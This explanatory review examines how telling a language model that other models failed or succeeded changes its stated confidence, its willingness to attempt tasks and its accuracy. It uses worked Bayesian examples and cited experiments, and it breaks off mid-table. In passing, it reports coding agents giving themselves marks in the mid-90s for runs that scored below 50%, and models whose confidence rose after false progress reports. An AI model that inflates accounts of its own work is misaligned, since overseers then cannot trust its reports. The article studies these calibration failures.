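# How mentions of other models' failures change a language model's confidence, willingness to try, and accuracy

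## Three things a cue can change: confidence, willingness and accuracy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to a prompt, which is text that sets out the task and often includes other information. A prompt may include a *peer cue*, a statement about how other AI models did on the task or on similar ones. For example, a user might mention that another chatbot got the question wrong, or a researcher might introduce a test problem as one that every leading system has solved. A statement that the other models failed is a *failure cue*, and a statement that they succeeded is a *success cue*.

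A peer cue might matter because it carries information about how hard the task is. It may also affect a model somewhat as other people's results affect a person, since models learn from human writing, which is full of people who lose heart or rise to a challenge. Whether any of this happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what one expects the cue to change.

Suppose a researcher asks the same model three times to repair a small program that miscounts the days in leap years. Each request is in a fresh conversation with one extra sentence at the top: "Other leading models failed this task," "Other leading models solved this task," or "The program has about forty lines." The last sentence is a *neutral control*, similar in length to the cues but with no bearing on competence. Because any added text can shift a model's output a little, comparing each cue with this control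 lets the researcher attribute the remaining difference to the cue's content.

The failure cue could change the model's confidence, its willingness to try and its accuracy. The model might put its chance of success at 80% under the neutral prompt and 60% after the cue. It might pass the task to a human if given the option. Its repair might be worse, or it might be better if the warning led the model to check a case it would otherwise have skipped. These three don't necessarily change together. The same model can also succeed on one run of a prompt and fail on the next, so an experiment needs many tasks and preferably several runs of each.

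### Confidence, willingness and forced accuracy

*Self-assessed competence* covers anything a model states or shows about its own chance of doing a task correctly. Its most direct form is *prospective confidence*, the probability of success a model states before it attempts the task. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) measured this in *Blind Spots* by giving each model only the task description, asking it to "estimate the probability that you will complete this task successfully", and averaging five replies.

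*Retrospective confidence* is the probability a model gives, after answering, that its answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured it by showing each model a multiple-choice question with the model's own earlier answer and having it pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. The timing probably matters for peer cues. Before the attempt, a model has little to go on except the task description, so a remark about other models could affect its confidence a lot. Afterwards it can inspect its own work, so the remark would probably have less effect. An experiment that found no effect on retrospective confidence would therefore not rule out an effect on confidence before the attempt.

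*Willingness to attempt* is how often a model tries a task when it is allowed to decline it, hand it over or stop. *Forced accuracy* is the share of tasks it gets right when it must answer all of them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* argues that confidence affects willingness, but a model can also state a low probability of success and still attempt the task. Because the model can't opt out, forced accuracy is the closest of these measures to what people ordinarily mean by ability.

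*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy across eight tasks was the same whether or not the prompt asked for a confidence figure, which suggests that confidence and accuracy can be measured in the same run. But cues of attitude in the prompt's wording consistently raised stated confidence in three small open models, and weakened its link with the probabilities the models assigned internally. Those cues concerned tone rather than other models' records, so they are only indirect evidence about peer cues.

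A model can also show confidence without stating a number. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, told three models from 2024 to think again and counted how often each kept its answer. On questions of causal judgement, Mistral Large 2 gave a confidence of at least 95 out of 100 for 86% of its answers, yet kept only 13% of them after a bare request to reconsider. It kept 98% when the request was worded slightly differently and followed a question about confidence. These models are old, but a swing of 85 percentage points from changes unrelated to the question is a good argument for neutral controls.

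### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates: of the tasks to which a well-calibrated model gives 70%, it solves about 70%. The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap:

overconfidence gap = mean stated probability − success rate

If a model states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n tasks and solves k of them, the gap is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n − k/n. A model that states 80% on average and solves 60 of 100 tasks has a gap of 20 percentage points. A model can have a gap of zero and still be poorly calibrated, because overestimates on hard tasks can cancel out underestimates on easy ones. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of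 0.25.

*Discrimination* is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it will solve from those it will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If we pick at random one task the model solved and one it failed, AUROC is the probability that the model stated higher confidence for the one it solved, with ties counting half. Uninformative confidence gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence estimates, so subtracting 20 points from every estimate leaves it unchanged but lowers the overconfidence gap by 20 points.

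In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its probabilities were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as estimates of how often it would succeed.

If models start out overconfident, a failure cue that lowers all their estimates will make them look better calibrated, even if they know no more than before about which tasks they will fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) observed this with a different change of wording in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They asked models for the probability that a proposed software fix was correct, either directly or after telling them to look for bugs first. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instruction lowered the estimates by 11 points on fixes that worked and by 12 points on fixes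 that failed. The average estimate moved closer to the actual success rate, but AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55, so the model was no better at telling working fixes from failed ones.

Estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 instead fell further on the bad fixes than on the good ones (by 18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This would be expected if the instruction had made the models more discerning, but with only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant. A failure cue could likewise make a model more discerning or lower its confidence in good and bad answers alike, and mean confidence alone cannot distinguish these effects.

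### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A model faces 100 tasks and may skip any of them. It gets one point for each task it solves and nothing for a skip or a wrong answer. In separate runs with the same two prompts, it must answer every task.

| | Neutral prompt | Failure cue |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 90 | 60 |
| Tasks solved (the score) | 57 | 42 |
| Accuracy on attempted tasks | 63% | 70% |
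| Forced accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Forced accuracy is 60% in both conditions, so the failure cue changes only the model's willingness to attempt tasks. The score drops 15 points because the model attempts fewer tasks, while accuracy on the tasks it does attempt rises. Either measure alone would be misleading about the cue's effect on ability.

This calculation assumes that the model can solve the same 60 tasks under both prompts. Under the neutral prompt it skipped 10 tasks, 3 of which it could have solved. Under the failure cue it skipped 40, 18 of which it could have solved. The 30 extra skips were therefore 15 tasks it would have got right and 15 it would have got wrong. Dropping 30 of its 90 attempts at random would have given up 19 solvable tasks on average, so the model chose which extra tasks to skip slightly better than chance. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses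 one, both runs score 24 (57 − 33 for the neutral run and 42 − 18 for the cued run). With a heavier penalty for wrong answers, the cued run scores higher.

Stated confidence could also change independently. Suppose mean prospective confidence is 80% under the neutral prompt and 65% after the failure cue, while forced accuracy stays at 60%. The overconfidence gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, so the model looks much better calibrated even though its ability hasn't changed.

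*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides real data with a similar structure, though without a peer cue. It tested several models on hard questions, sometimes requiring an answer and sometimes letting them abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28.2% of all questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer, and on 41.5% when the prompt also told it to reflect on effort, ability and confidence before deciding. Most of that rise presumably comes from the questions it skipped. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 52.4% when it had to answer to 52.5% when it could abstain, and its abstentions were almost no help in predicting its failures. Yet reflection made its ratings before the task more informative about where it would fail. The model did not act on that information, so we cannot infer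 willingness from confidence.

### Where self-assessment stands without a cue

None of the following experiments put a peer cue in the prompt. They matter because a cue acts on the confidence a model already has, and most current models are overconfident.

Suvarna and colleagues tested models on terminal tasks, in which an AI agent configures systems or repairs code by typing commands at a command line. They compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Before trying a task, each model stated how confident it was that it would succeed, an approach Barkan, Black and Sourbut had used in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Each model then made up to 32 attempts at the task, which gave a decent estimate of its true success rate. All three models were overconfident on both the easier and the harder set of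 tasks. Stated confidence exceeded the success rate by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder set for GLM-5.2, 22 and 24 for Tmax-9B, and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Qwen3.5-9B forecast roughly 80% success on tasks where it achieved 42%. The small models' Brier scores on the easier set were between 0.30 and 0.40, so they would have scored better by forecasting 50% every time. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, so a truthful failure cue could bring their confidence closer to their actual success rates.

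On one task from this work, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32. A single case proves little, but this result would fit if forecasts depended on how manageable the task looks and only slightly on which model is attempting it.

Seeing the finished work does not reliably help a model judge whether the attempt succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before, during and after attempts at 100 difficult software tasks, each from a separate copy of the model doing the work. Before the attempt, GPT-5.2-Codex expected about 70% success and Gemini 3 Pro expected 99%, but they achieved 35% and 22%. Afterwards, their estimates were 73% and 77%. AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, was slightly lower after the attempt than before it for all three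 models tested, but the samples were too small to support a firm conclusion.

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell during the work, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It passed through the true success rate of 27% on the way down. But the model lost confidence in successful runs about as fast as in failing ones, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. If someone had inserted a failure cue halfway through and measured only the average, the cue would have seemed to make the model more realistic.

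Models are also too optimistic on other long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), mean confidence was 77% halfway through and still 65% at the end, while the success rate was 31%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) studies eight models acting as agents that find and handle objects in an environment. The models kept the same forecast of the outcome from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and in 90.9% of those cases they predicted that the agent would meet every requirement. But their confidence rose on average after they reported progress, even when the report was false.

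Overconfidence is not universal, however. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked coding agents to score their own work after rebuilding existing programs from scratch, with hidden tests supplying the real score. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a mark in the mid-90s for a run that had scored below 50%. Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Part of this may be a ceiling effect: Opus 5's accuracy on these tasks was 96.8%, which leaves about 3 points in which to be overconfident. (These self-scores are estimates of how good the work is, not probabilities of success, so the 20 points are not strictly comparable with the gaps for terminal tasks.)

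Ceiling effects could also distort experiments on peer cues. If a model's stated confidence is already 99%, a success cue can hardly raise it, but a failure cue can lower it a lot. If failure cues turned out to have larger effects than success cues, the reason could be that confidence had more room to fall than to rise. Researchers would want to check models or tasks with middling confidence before giving the difference a psychological explanation.

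A probability may not be the best thing to ask a model for. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other dimensions, including effort, ability and how pleasant the task was. Effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Using the best single rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average, depending on the difficulty of the tasks and whether the models were proprietary or open. Effort ratings were also less optimistic, and their advantage was clearest on reasoning tasks. Confidence and ability did better when the model only had to recall a fact, which makes sense because a wrong fact takes no more effort to produce than a right one. Ratings such as pleasantness were of little use.

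### Why a self-efficacy questionnaire is the wrong instrument

Psychologists measure people's belief in their own competence with questionnaires such as the General Self-Efficacy Scale, in which respondents rate ten statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), for a total between 10 and 40. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave this scale to ten models, both with no task beforehand and after three mathematics questions, three common-sense questions or three texts to summarise. The models averaged 23.58, against a human norm of 29.55.

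Models with identical results can rate themselves very differently. Every model answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18 on the self-rating scale in all four conditions, and Grok 4 scored 31 in all four. Qwen3-30B went from 10, the lowest possible total, with no task to 30 after the mathematics. These scores are not a sign of modesty about the tasks. Because accuracy was 100%, these two sets of questions could not have revealed a correlation between self-rating and performance even if one existed.

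The National Cancer Institute's *self efficacy* explains that the scale was designed to predict how people cope with daily hassles and adapt after stressful events. Several of its statements assume that the respondent is a person with aims, nerves and opponents. The ten models gave the statement about getting one's way against opposition a combined 11 or 12 points, where 10 is the minimum. A low score there may reflect training that discourages a model from describing itself as a person, and it doesn't show whether the model can do arithmetic. Jackson and colleagues themselves call this a "construct mismatch".

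A total score such as 23 out of 40 is not a probability, so subtracting a success rate from it does not give an overconfidence gap. If a model has one general score for all its tasks, that score also cannot rank them, so its AUROC is 0.5. A failure cue might lower the total without changing the model's estimate for any particular task, or change those estimates without lowering the total.

Imperial College London's *What is self-efficacy?* quotes Albert Bandura, the psychologist behind the concept, as saying that self-efficacy scales "must be tailored to the particular domain of functioning". It also reports his advice to ask people what they *can* do rather than what they *will* do, because "can" is a judgement of capability and "will" is a statement of intention. The distinction matters for models too. A model that expects to give up early could, without contradiction, state a low probability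 that it *will* complete a task it is able to do. A drop in willingness would then look like a drop in how capable the model thinks it is. It is safer to ask how likely the model is to succeed if it has to see the task through.

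## When another model's failure is good evidence about one's own chances

A model that lowers its stated chance of success after being told that another model failed may be reasoning well. If a model of similar ability has failed a task, the task is probably harder than it looked. The drop in confidence is a bias only if it is larger or smaller than the evidence justifies.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the justified drop. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

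posterior odds = prior odds × P(rival fails | I would succeed) / P(rival fails | I would fail)

The prior odds are the model's odds of solving the task before the cue, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the rival fails on tasks this model would solve, divided by how often it fails on tasks this model would also fail. The further the ratio is below 1, the more the rival's failure should lower confidence. If the ratio is 1, as it is for an arbitrary number in the prompt, confidence should not change.

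Suppose a model is 60% confident, before attempting a task, that it will succeed, so its prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Suppose also that a rival of similar ability fails 30% of the tasks this model would solve and 80% of the tasks this model would fail. If the rival fails this task, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the posterior odds are 1.5 × 0.375 ≈ 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. The model should therefore lower its confidence by 24 points.

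Now suppose the rival is much weaker, and fails 90% of the tasks this model would solve and 95% of those it would fail. The ratio is 0.95, and confidence should only fall to about 59%. This rival fails at nearly everything, so one more failure is hardly news. Its success would be a different matter, and should raise confidence to 75%. (For the similar rival, a success should raise it to 84%.)

These rises and falls balance out, because the similar rival fails half of all tasks and the average of 36% and 84% is 60%. So if researchers attach true cues to a representative set of tasks, a well-calibrated model's mean confidence shouldn't change.

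The rule gives the size of the update but doesn't correct a wrong starting estimate. If a model's stated confidence is 80% but its true success rate is 60%, the similar rival's failure would lower its confidence to 60%, when it should be 36%. The model would have updated by the correct ratio but would still be overconfident by 24 points.

### How often models fail together

The likelihood ratio depends on how far two models' errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for this, which holds for any two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

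P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same tasks. It is about 0.49 for the similar rival above and about 0.09 for the weak rival. If the two models have equal error rates, the identity implies that confidence after the rival's failure should be the prior multiplied by (1 − ρ).

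*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured these correlations across up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column below applies the simplified rule to Chen's averages, so it assumes the two models are equally accurate.

| Tasks | Average error correlation | Where 60% should fall after one rival's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0.25 | 45% |
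| Competitive programming | 0.27 | 44% |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad and fairly hard knowledge test | 0.38 | 37% |
| A mix of easier benchmarks | 0.46 | 32% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.53 | 28% |

None of the prompts here mentioned another model's failure, so these figures show how a model should respond to such a mention, not how any model does. They are also rough, because part of the correlation arises from some tasks being visibly hard, and a model that can detect this has already allowed for it in its prior. That part may be small, however. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and found an average error correlation of 0.39. Shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement reduced the correlation to 0.06. Human disagreement is only a proxy for difficulty, but most of the correlation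 seems to come from something other than difficulty.

Another model's failure is the strongest evidence when it is a copy of the same model. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model, against 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. A model that learns that another copy of itself has failed should therefore lower its estimate of its own chances from 60% to about 12%. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* with pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for one agent weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not weaken it further.

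Other comparisons also suggest that the developer's name should carry little weight. On MMLU-Pro, Chen's correlations were 0.40 within model families and 0.38 across them, which changes the final confidence by about one percentage point. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger gap, 0.36 against 0.26, using classifiers applied to the models' internal activations, but even that changes the final confidence by only 6 points. If a model lost far more confidence after a failure by a model in its own family than after one by an equally able competitor, this kind of evidence would not explain the difference.

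The other model's ability matters more. The failure of a rival that fails 92% of tasks, like the weak one above, can't justify lowering confidence from 60% to below 57%, however closely the two models' mistakes match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found across more than 350 models that the more accurate ones were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they had different developers. On one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, distinguish this error agreement, where both models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, from joint failure, where both are wrong when at least one is. A mention that another model failed, with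 no further detail, is mainly evidence about joint failure, though error agreement also matters for accuracy.

Cues often mention several other models, whose failures are not independent evidence. By a standard formula from survey sampling, Kohli's nine models count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. If a model treated nine failures as independent and multiplied its odds of success by 0.375 for each, its confidence would fall from 60% to about 0.02%. If it counted them as two failures, its confidence would fall to 17%.

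That is only a rough guide, because correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails. Chen found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the competition mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. A long list of failures makes it more likely that the task is one that every model fails. The answer format also affects how often every model fails. At least one model picked the right option on each of 79 graduate-level science questions, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on the same 10. When many models guess among a few options, at least one is likely to guess correctly.

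### One question or a whole benchmark

A prompt might mention that another model failed the same question, or that it scored 30% on the benchmark the question comes from. Either statement can lower average confidence, but the benchmark score doesn't show which questions are hard.

If a model applies the same likelihood ratio to every question, it multiplies all its odds by that ratio. With a ratio of 0.375, confidence of 80% falls to 60% and confidence of 50% falls to 27%. The questions keep the same ranking, so the model's AUROC doesn't change.

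Records for individual questions can be much more informative. A model that assigns a 60% chance of success to every question has an AUROC of 0.5. If it is given the similar rival's result on each question, its estimates become 36% where the rival failed and 84% where the rival succeeded, and its AUROC rises to 0.75. With the weak rival's results, its AUROC rises only to 0.525. Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs not far above 0.5 when coding models judged their own attempts, so a comparable rival's record might well be more informative than the model's own forecast.

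If a researcher puts "other models failed this question" above every question, the cue never varies, so it can't help the model rank the questions. If AUROC rose anyway, it would probably be because the model examined the questions more carefully. To test whether models use question-level information, researchers would need to show other models' real record on each question, with failure cues on some questions and success cues on others.

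### Selected, outdated and false cues

Some questions are included in a benchmark because other models failed them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, by testing each submission on several leading models and rejecting any that the models could answer. They logged over 70,000 attempts and passed about 13,000 questions on to human reviewers. Because of this selection process, "leading models failed this" is true of almost any question in the benchmark. If a model recognises the source, its confidence should already reflect those failures. Otherwise, a mention of them gives it roughly the same information as the benchmark's name would.

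Choosing questions this way also favors those with a wrong answer key, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models fail all of those and 20% of the rest. Then 21% of the questions that pass the filter have a wrong key, before any human review. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the benchmark's 2,500 questions as released. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong, after these were corrected. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) checked 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

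If the answer key is wrong, a model can answer correctly and still be marked wrong. Another model's failure is still good evidence that this model will be marked wrong, but poor evidence that its answer is wrong. An experimenter who asks for "your probability of success" should specify whether success means being right or being marked right.

Cues also go out of date as models improve. At the launch of Humanity's Last Exam, the models that Phan and colleagues tested scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. By July 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) put frontier models at roughly 20–40%. For a model released in late 2026, a leading model from early 2025 is a weak rival, so its failure should barely matter. If the cue is undated and the model assigns equal probability to the unnamed rival being the similar one or the weak one, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.875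 and confidence should fall to 51%.

The cue may also be false. Suppose a model thinks the statement is equally likely to be honest or to have been written regardless of what the rival did. Even with the similar rival, its confidence should then fall only to 52%. Researchers who assign cues at random create the second case, because their cues are unrelated to how hard the tasks are. A well-calibrated model that believes such a cue becomes underconfident, which is a reasonable error if it couldn't have detected the falsehood.

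### Whether information can justify a worse answer

Lower confidence can justify skipping more tasks. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a task is worth attempting only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The similar rival's failure lowers the model's confidence from 60% to 36%, so it should skip the task, while the weak rival's failure lowers it only to 59%, so it should still try. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should attempt the task in either case.

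A failure cue seems to affect forced accuracy, a model's accuracy when it must answer, differently. The model should give the answer it thinks most likely, and the cue usually makes every candidate answer look less certain without making a different one look best. Because the model could also always ignore the cue, true information, properly understood, should never lower its expected accuracy.

Another model's failure might even raise a model's own chance of answering correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave a multiple-choice legal test to 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. When models share a tempting mistake like this, a mention of other models' failure is evidence against the tempting option.

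For example, suppose a model gives option A a 50% chance of being correct, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. It also believes that a rival would pick A 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time, whichever is correct. Learning that the rival failed reduces A to 25% and raises B to 45%, so the model should switch to B. It ends up less confident in its answer than it was before (45% against 50%), but its chance of being right is 20 points higher than if it had stayed with A. Of course, if the cue is false, the same reasoning could move it off a correct answer. (A cue that reveals the rival's actual answer raises the separate problem of copying.)

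A good objection to the claim that forced accuracy should never fall is that beliefs about difficulty can rationally change effort. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) describes a resource-rational account, on which further thought is worthwhile only while the expected improvement outweighs the resources it uses. Suppose long reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises a model's chance of success by more than 10 points, and it normally raises that chance from 40% to 60%. The model should reason at length. Then it learns that another model failed, and correctly concludes that its chances are 30% with a quick attempt and 36% with a long one. It now answers quickly and solves 30% of such tasks, though under a neutral prompt it would have worked longer and solved 36%.

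The same reasoning can also favour more effort, for instance if the rival's failure suggests that the obvious approach is wrong and that careful checking would reveal the error. So the objection shows that a fall in forced accuracy could be rational, but it doesn't predict one. It also depends on something penalising long answers, because otherwise a model has little reason to stop early.

It is unclear whether models adjust their effort this way, and the available evidence is about task difficulty, not statements about other models. On visual puzzles, Wang found that people's successful attempts at a given puzzle lasted longer than their failed ones, which fits with people giving up on some attempts early. Models reasoned longer on failed attempts, although the contrast was less clear on a relational reasoning task. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) had models divide a limited reasoning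 budget among 5, 10 or 20 questions. They reasoned more on harder questions, but this effect shrank as the budget tightened, and the points available barely affected their effort. They seemed to react to difficulty after starting a question rather than plan for it. If so, a warning beforehand may not change their effort much.

Some results do look more like giving up. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that three earlier reasoning models reasoned longer as puzzles grew more complex, but past some point reasoned less, despite having plenty of budget left. Newer models can show a similar decline. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens (units of text) on failed problems at the easiest of four levels and 73,900 on failed problems at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also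 used fewer tokens, but Kimi K2.6's average over all problems rose slightly. An experiment on peer cues should therefore record how much reasoning each model does. If forced accuracy falls while the amount of reasoning stays the same, reduced effort is a much less likely explanation.

### Learning from peers in practice

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, studied whether language models benefit from watching their peers. The evidence is indirect, because the agents saw their peers' choices and rewards, and the outcome measured was reward, not stated confidence.

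In an experiment by Jha and colleagues, ten agents chose among 25 options in each of 100 rounds, learning the options' different average payoffs by trying them. Before each choice, an agent could look at one peer's last choice and payoff. The researchers first tested a simple algorithm that favours options with high estimated payoffs but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. A version that could also choose a peer to observe earned 25.68 more reward over the 100 rounds than the version that learned alone, so the peers' experience could help an agent that used it well.

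Three language models (Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B) did not clearly gain from access to peers. Agents with access earned 1.5% more, 4.0% more and 20.7% less total reward, respectively, than agents running on the same model without it. None of the differences was statistically significant when token use was equal. Agents with access also earned 30%, 42% and 52% less reward per token, though only GPT-OSS-20B's drop was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

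When GPT-OSS agents copied an option, 93.2% of the time it was better than any they had found themselves. But they then settled on these options and stopped exploring, so the group discovered less. Qwen agents sometimes used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to observe that they ran out before choosing an option. They completed a choice in 81% of rounds, against 98% for solo agents. Reserving tokens for the choice fixed this, and forcing some independent exploration made GPT-OSS agents try more options, but neither change gave the social agents a reliable advantage. A peer cue might likewise hurt performance by taking up reasoning, without changing how capable the model thinks it is.

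Jha and colleagues then let agents write, revise and copy instruction files for a benchmark in which answers must satisfy several constraints. At equal token use, access to peers raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for GLM-5.3-Flash, and neither gain was statistically significant. But with access to peers, GLM found useful instructions sooner and GPT-OSS used fewer tokens. GLM agents that spread four observations across the run finished 2.4 points ahead of those that made all four in the first ten rounds, probably because their peers had produced something worth copying by the time of the later observations.

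## Experiments that tell a model how others performed

A direct test would give models the same tasks after telling them that others had failed, that others had succeeded, or something neutral, and would measure confidence, willingness to try, and accuracy when required to answer in each case. No published experiment appears to do this. In the closest ones, researchers gave a model another model's accuracy score, told it that other people had managed the task, or told it that it was in a contest. These experiments either change something besides the peer's record or omit most of the measurements, but they still help in judging how large an effect to expect.

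### Another model's accuracy without its answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, came closest to testing a pure peer cue. They asked language models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt described another model with the same training data, gave its accuracy on such questions, and let the first model change its answer. The researchers made up the other model and set its stated accuracy at levels from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

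Some versions of the prompt also gave the other model's answer. The relevant version replaced that answer with "xx", leaving only the other model's record: "This LLM is known to have 60% accuracy on this latitude dataset". This peer cue describes performance on a whole benchmark rather than on a single question.

The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions at each of six stated accuracies for the other model. When it could see its own first answer but not the other model's, it never changed its answer in 12,000 trials, whether the other model's stated accuracy was 50% or 100%.

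This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the cue came after the model had answered. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is much more likely to keep its earlier answer when it can see it. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. A model's confidence can also change a lot without changing which of two options it chooses. A cue given before the first attempt might have a larger effect.

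The design also has no neutral control, because every version of the second prompt mentions the other model. The researchers treated the version with the hidden answer as a baseline that adds no information, which isn't quite right if the model reasons as the previous section described. If a model with the same training data does no better than chance, the training data probably doesn't contain the answers, and confidence should fall. Comparing confidence at stated accuracies of 50% and 100% would test this, preferably with the accuracy stated before the first answer.

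### What social comparison theory predicts

Most of the other relevant experiments borrow from social comparison theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954. It holds that people judge their own abilities and opinions partly by comparing themselves with others. Upward comparisons, with people who are doing better, can make people feel inferior but can also spur them to compete. Downward comparisons, with people who are doing worse, can be reassuring and may lead people to make less effort.

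If models behaved like this, their confidence could move in the opposite direction from what the evidence justifies. A rival's failure is evidence that should lower a model's estimate of its own chances, but the downward comparison might raise the model's opinion of itself. A rival's success, as an upward comparison, might lower that opinion even though it should raise the estimate.

The two accounts can both be true, because they concern different judgements. A model told that others solved a task could reasonably think it more likely that it will solve the task too, but less likely that it will outperform them. An experiment could separate these judgements by asking the model for the probability of each outcome.

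The theory also suggests that the effect depends on who the others are. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies jealousy in models, treats upward comparison as the basic requirement for envy. It lists the other's superiority and the domain's relevance to one's self-image as the two main triggers for jealousy, and similarity to the other as an additional factor. If similarity also matters for language models, a remark about other AI models should have more effect than one about unnamed people, whom the best-known experiment used.

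### NegativePrompt

In *NegativePrompt*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding discouraging sentences to task instructions would improve performance. They wrote ten such sentences and tried each on five models that are now several generations old: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They used 24 simple tasks from Instruction Induction, such as finding the first letter of a word, and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench.

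Two of the sentences were meant to provoke upward comparison:

- "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?"
- "I've seen others do this much more efficiently and effectively."

Both contain a success cue, but neither is a clean test of one, because they don't mention AI models and the first also implies that the model itself has already failed. A third sentence, about the user's jealousy at how smoothly others finished their tasks, also mentions other people's success, although Wang and colleagues wrote it to evoke stress. It was the least effective of the ten. The most effective was "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set", which doesn't compare the model with anyone.

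Wang and colleagues chart each sentence's average score on both collections of tasks. They also give exact figures for each sentence on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Automated judges rated each answer for truthfulness and informativeness. A reply such as "I don't know" counts as truthful but not informative. Each cell below gives the percentage of truthful answers, then the percentage of informative ones.

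| Added sentence | Flan-T5 | Vicuna | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 / 45 | 39 / 31 | 72 / 34 |
| "Everyone else managed to do it…" | 33 / 68 | 48 / 18 | 78 / 28 |
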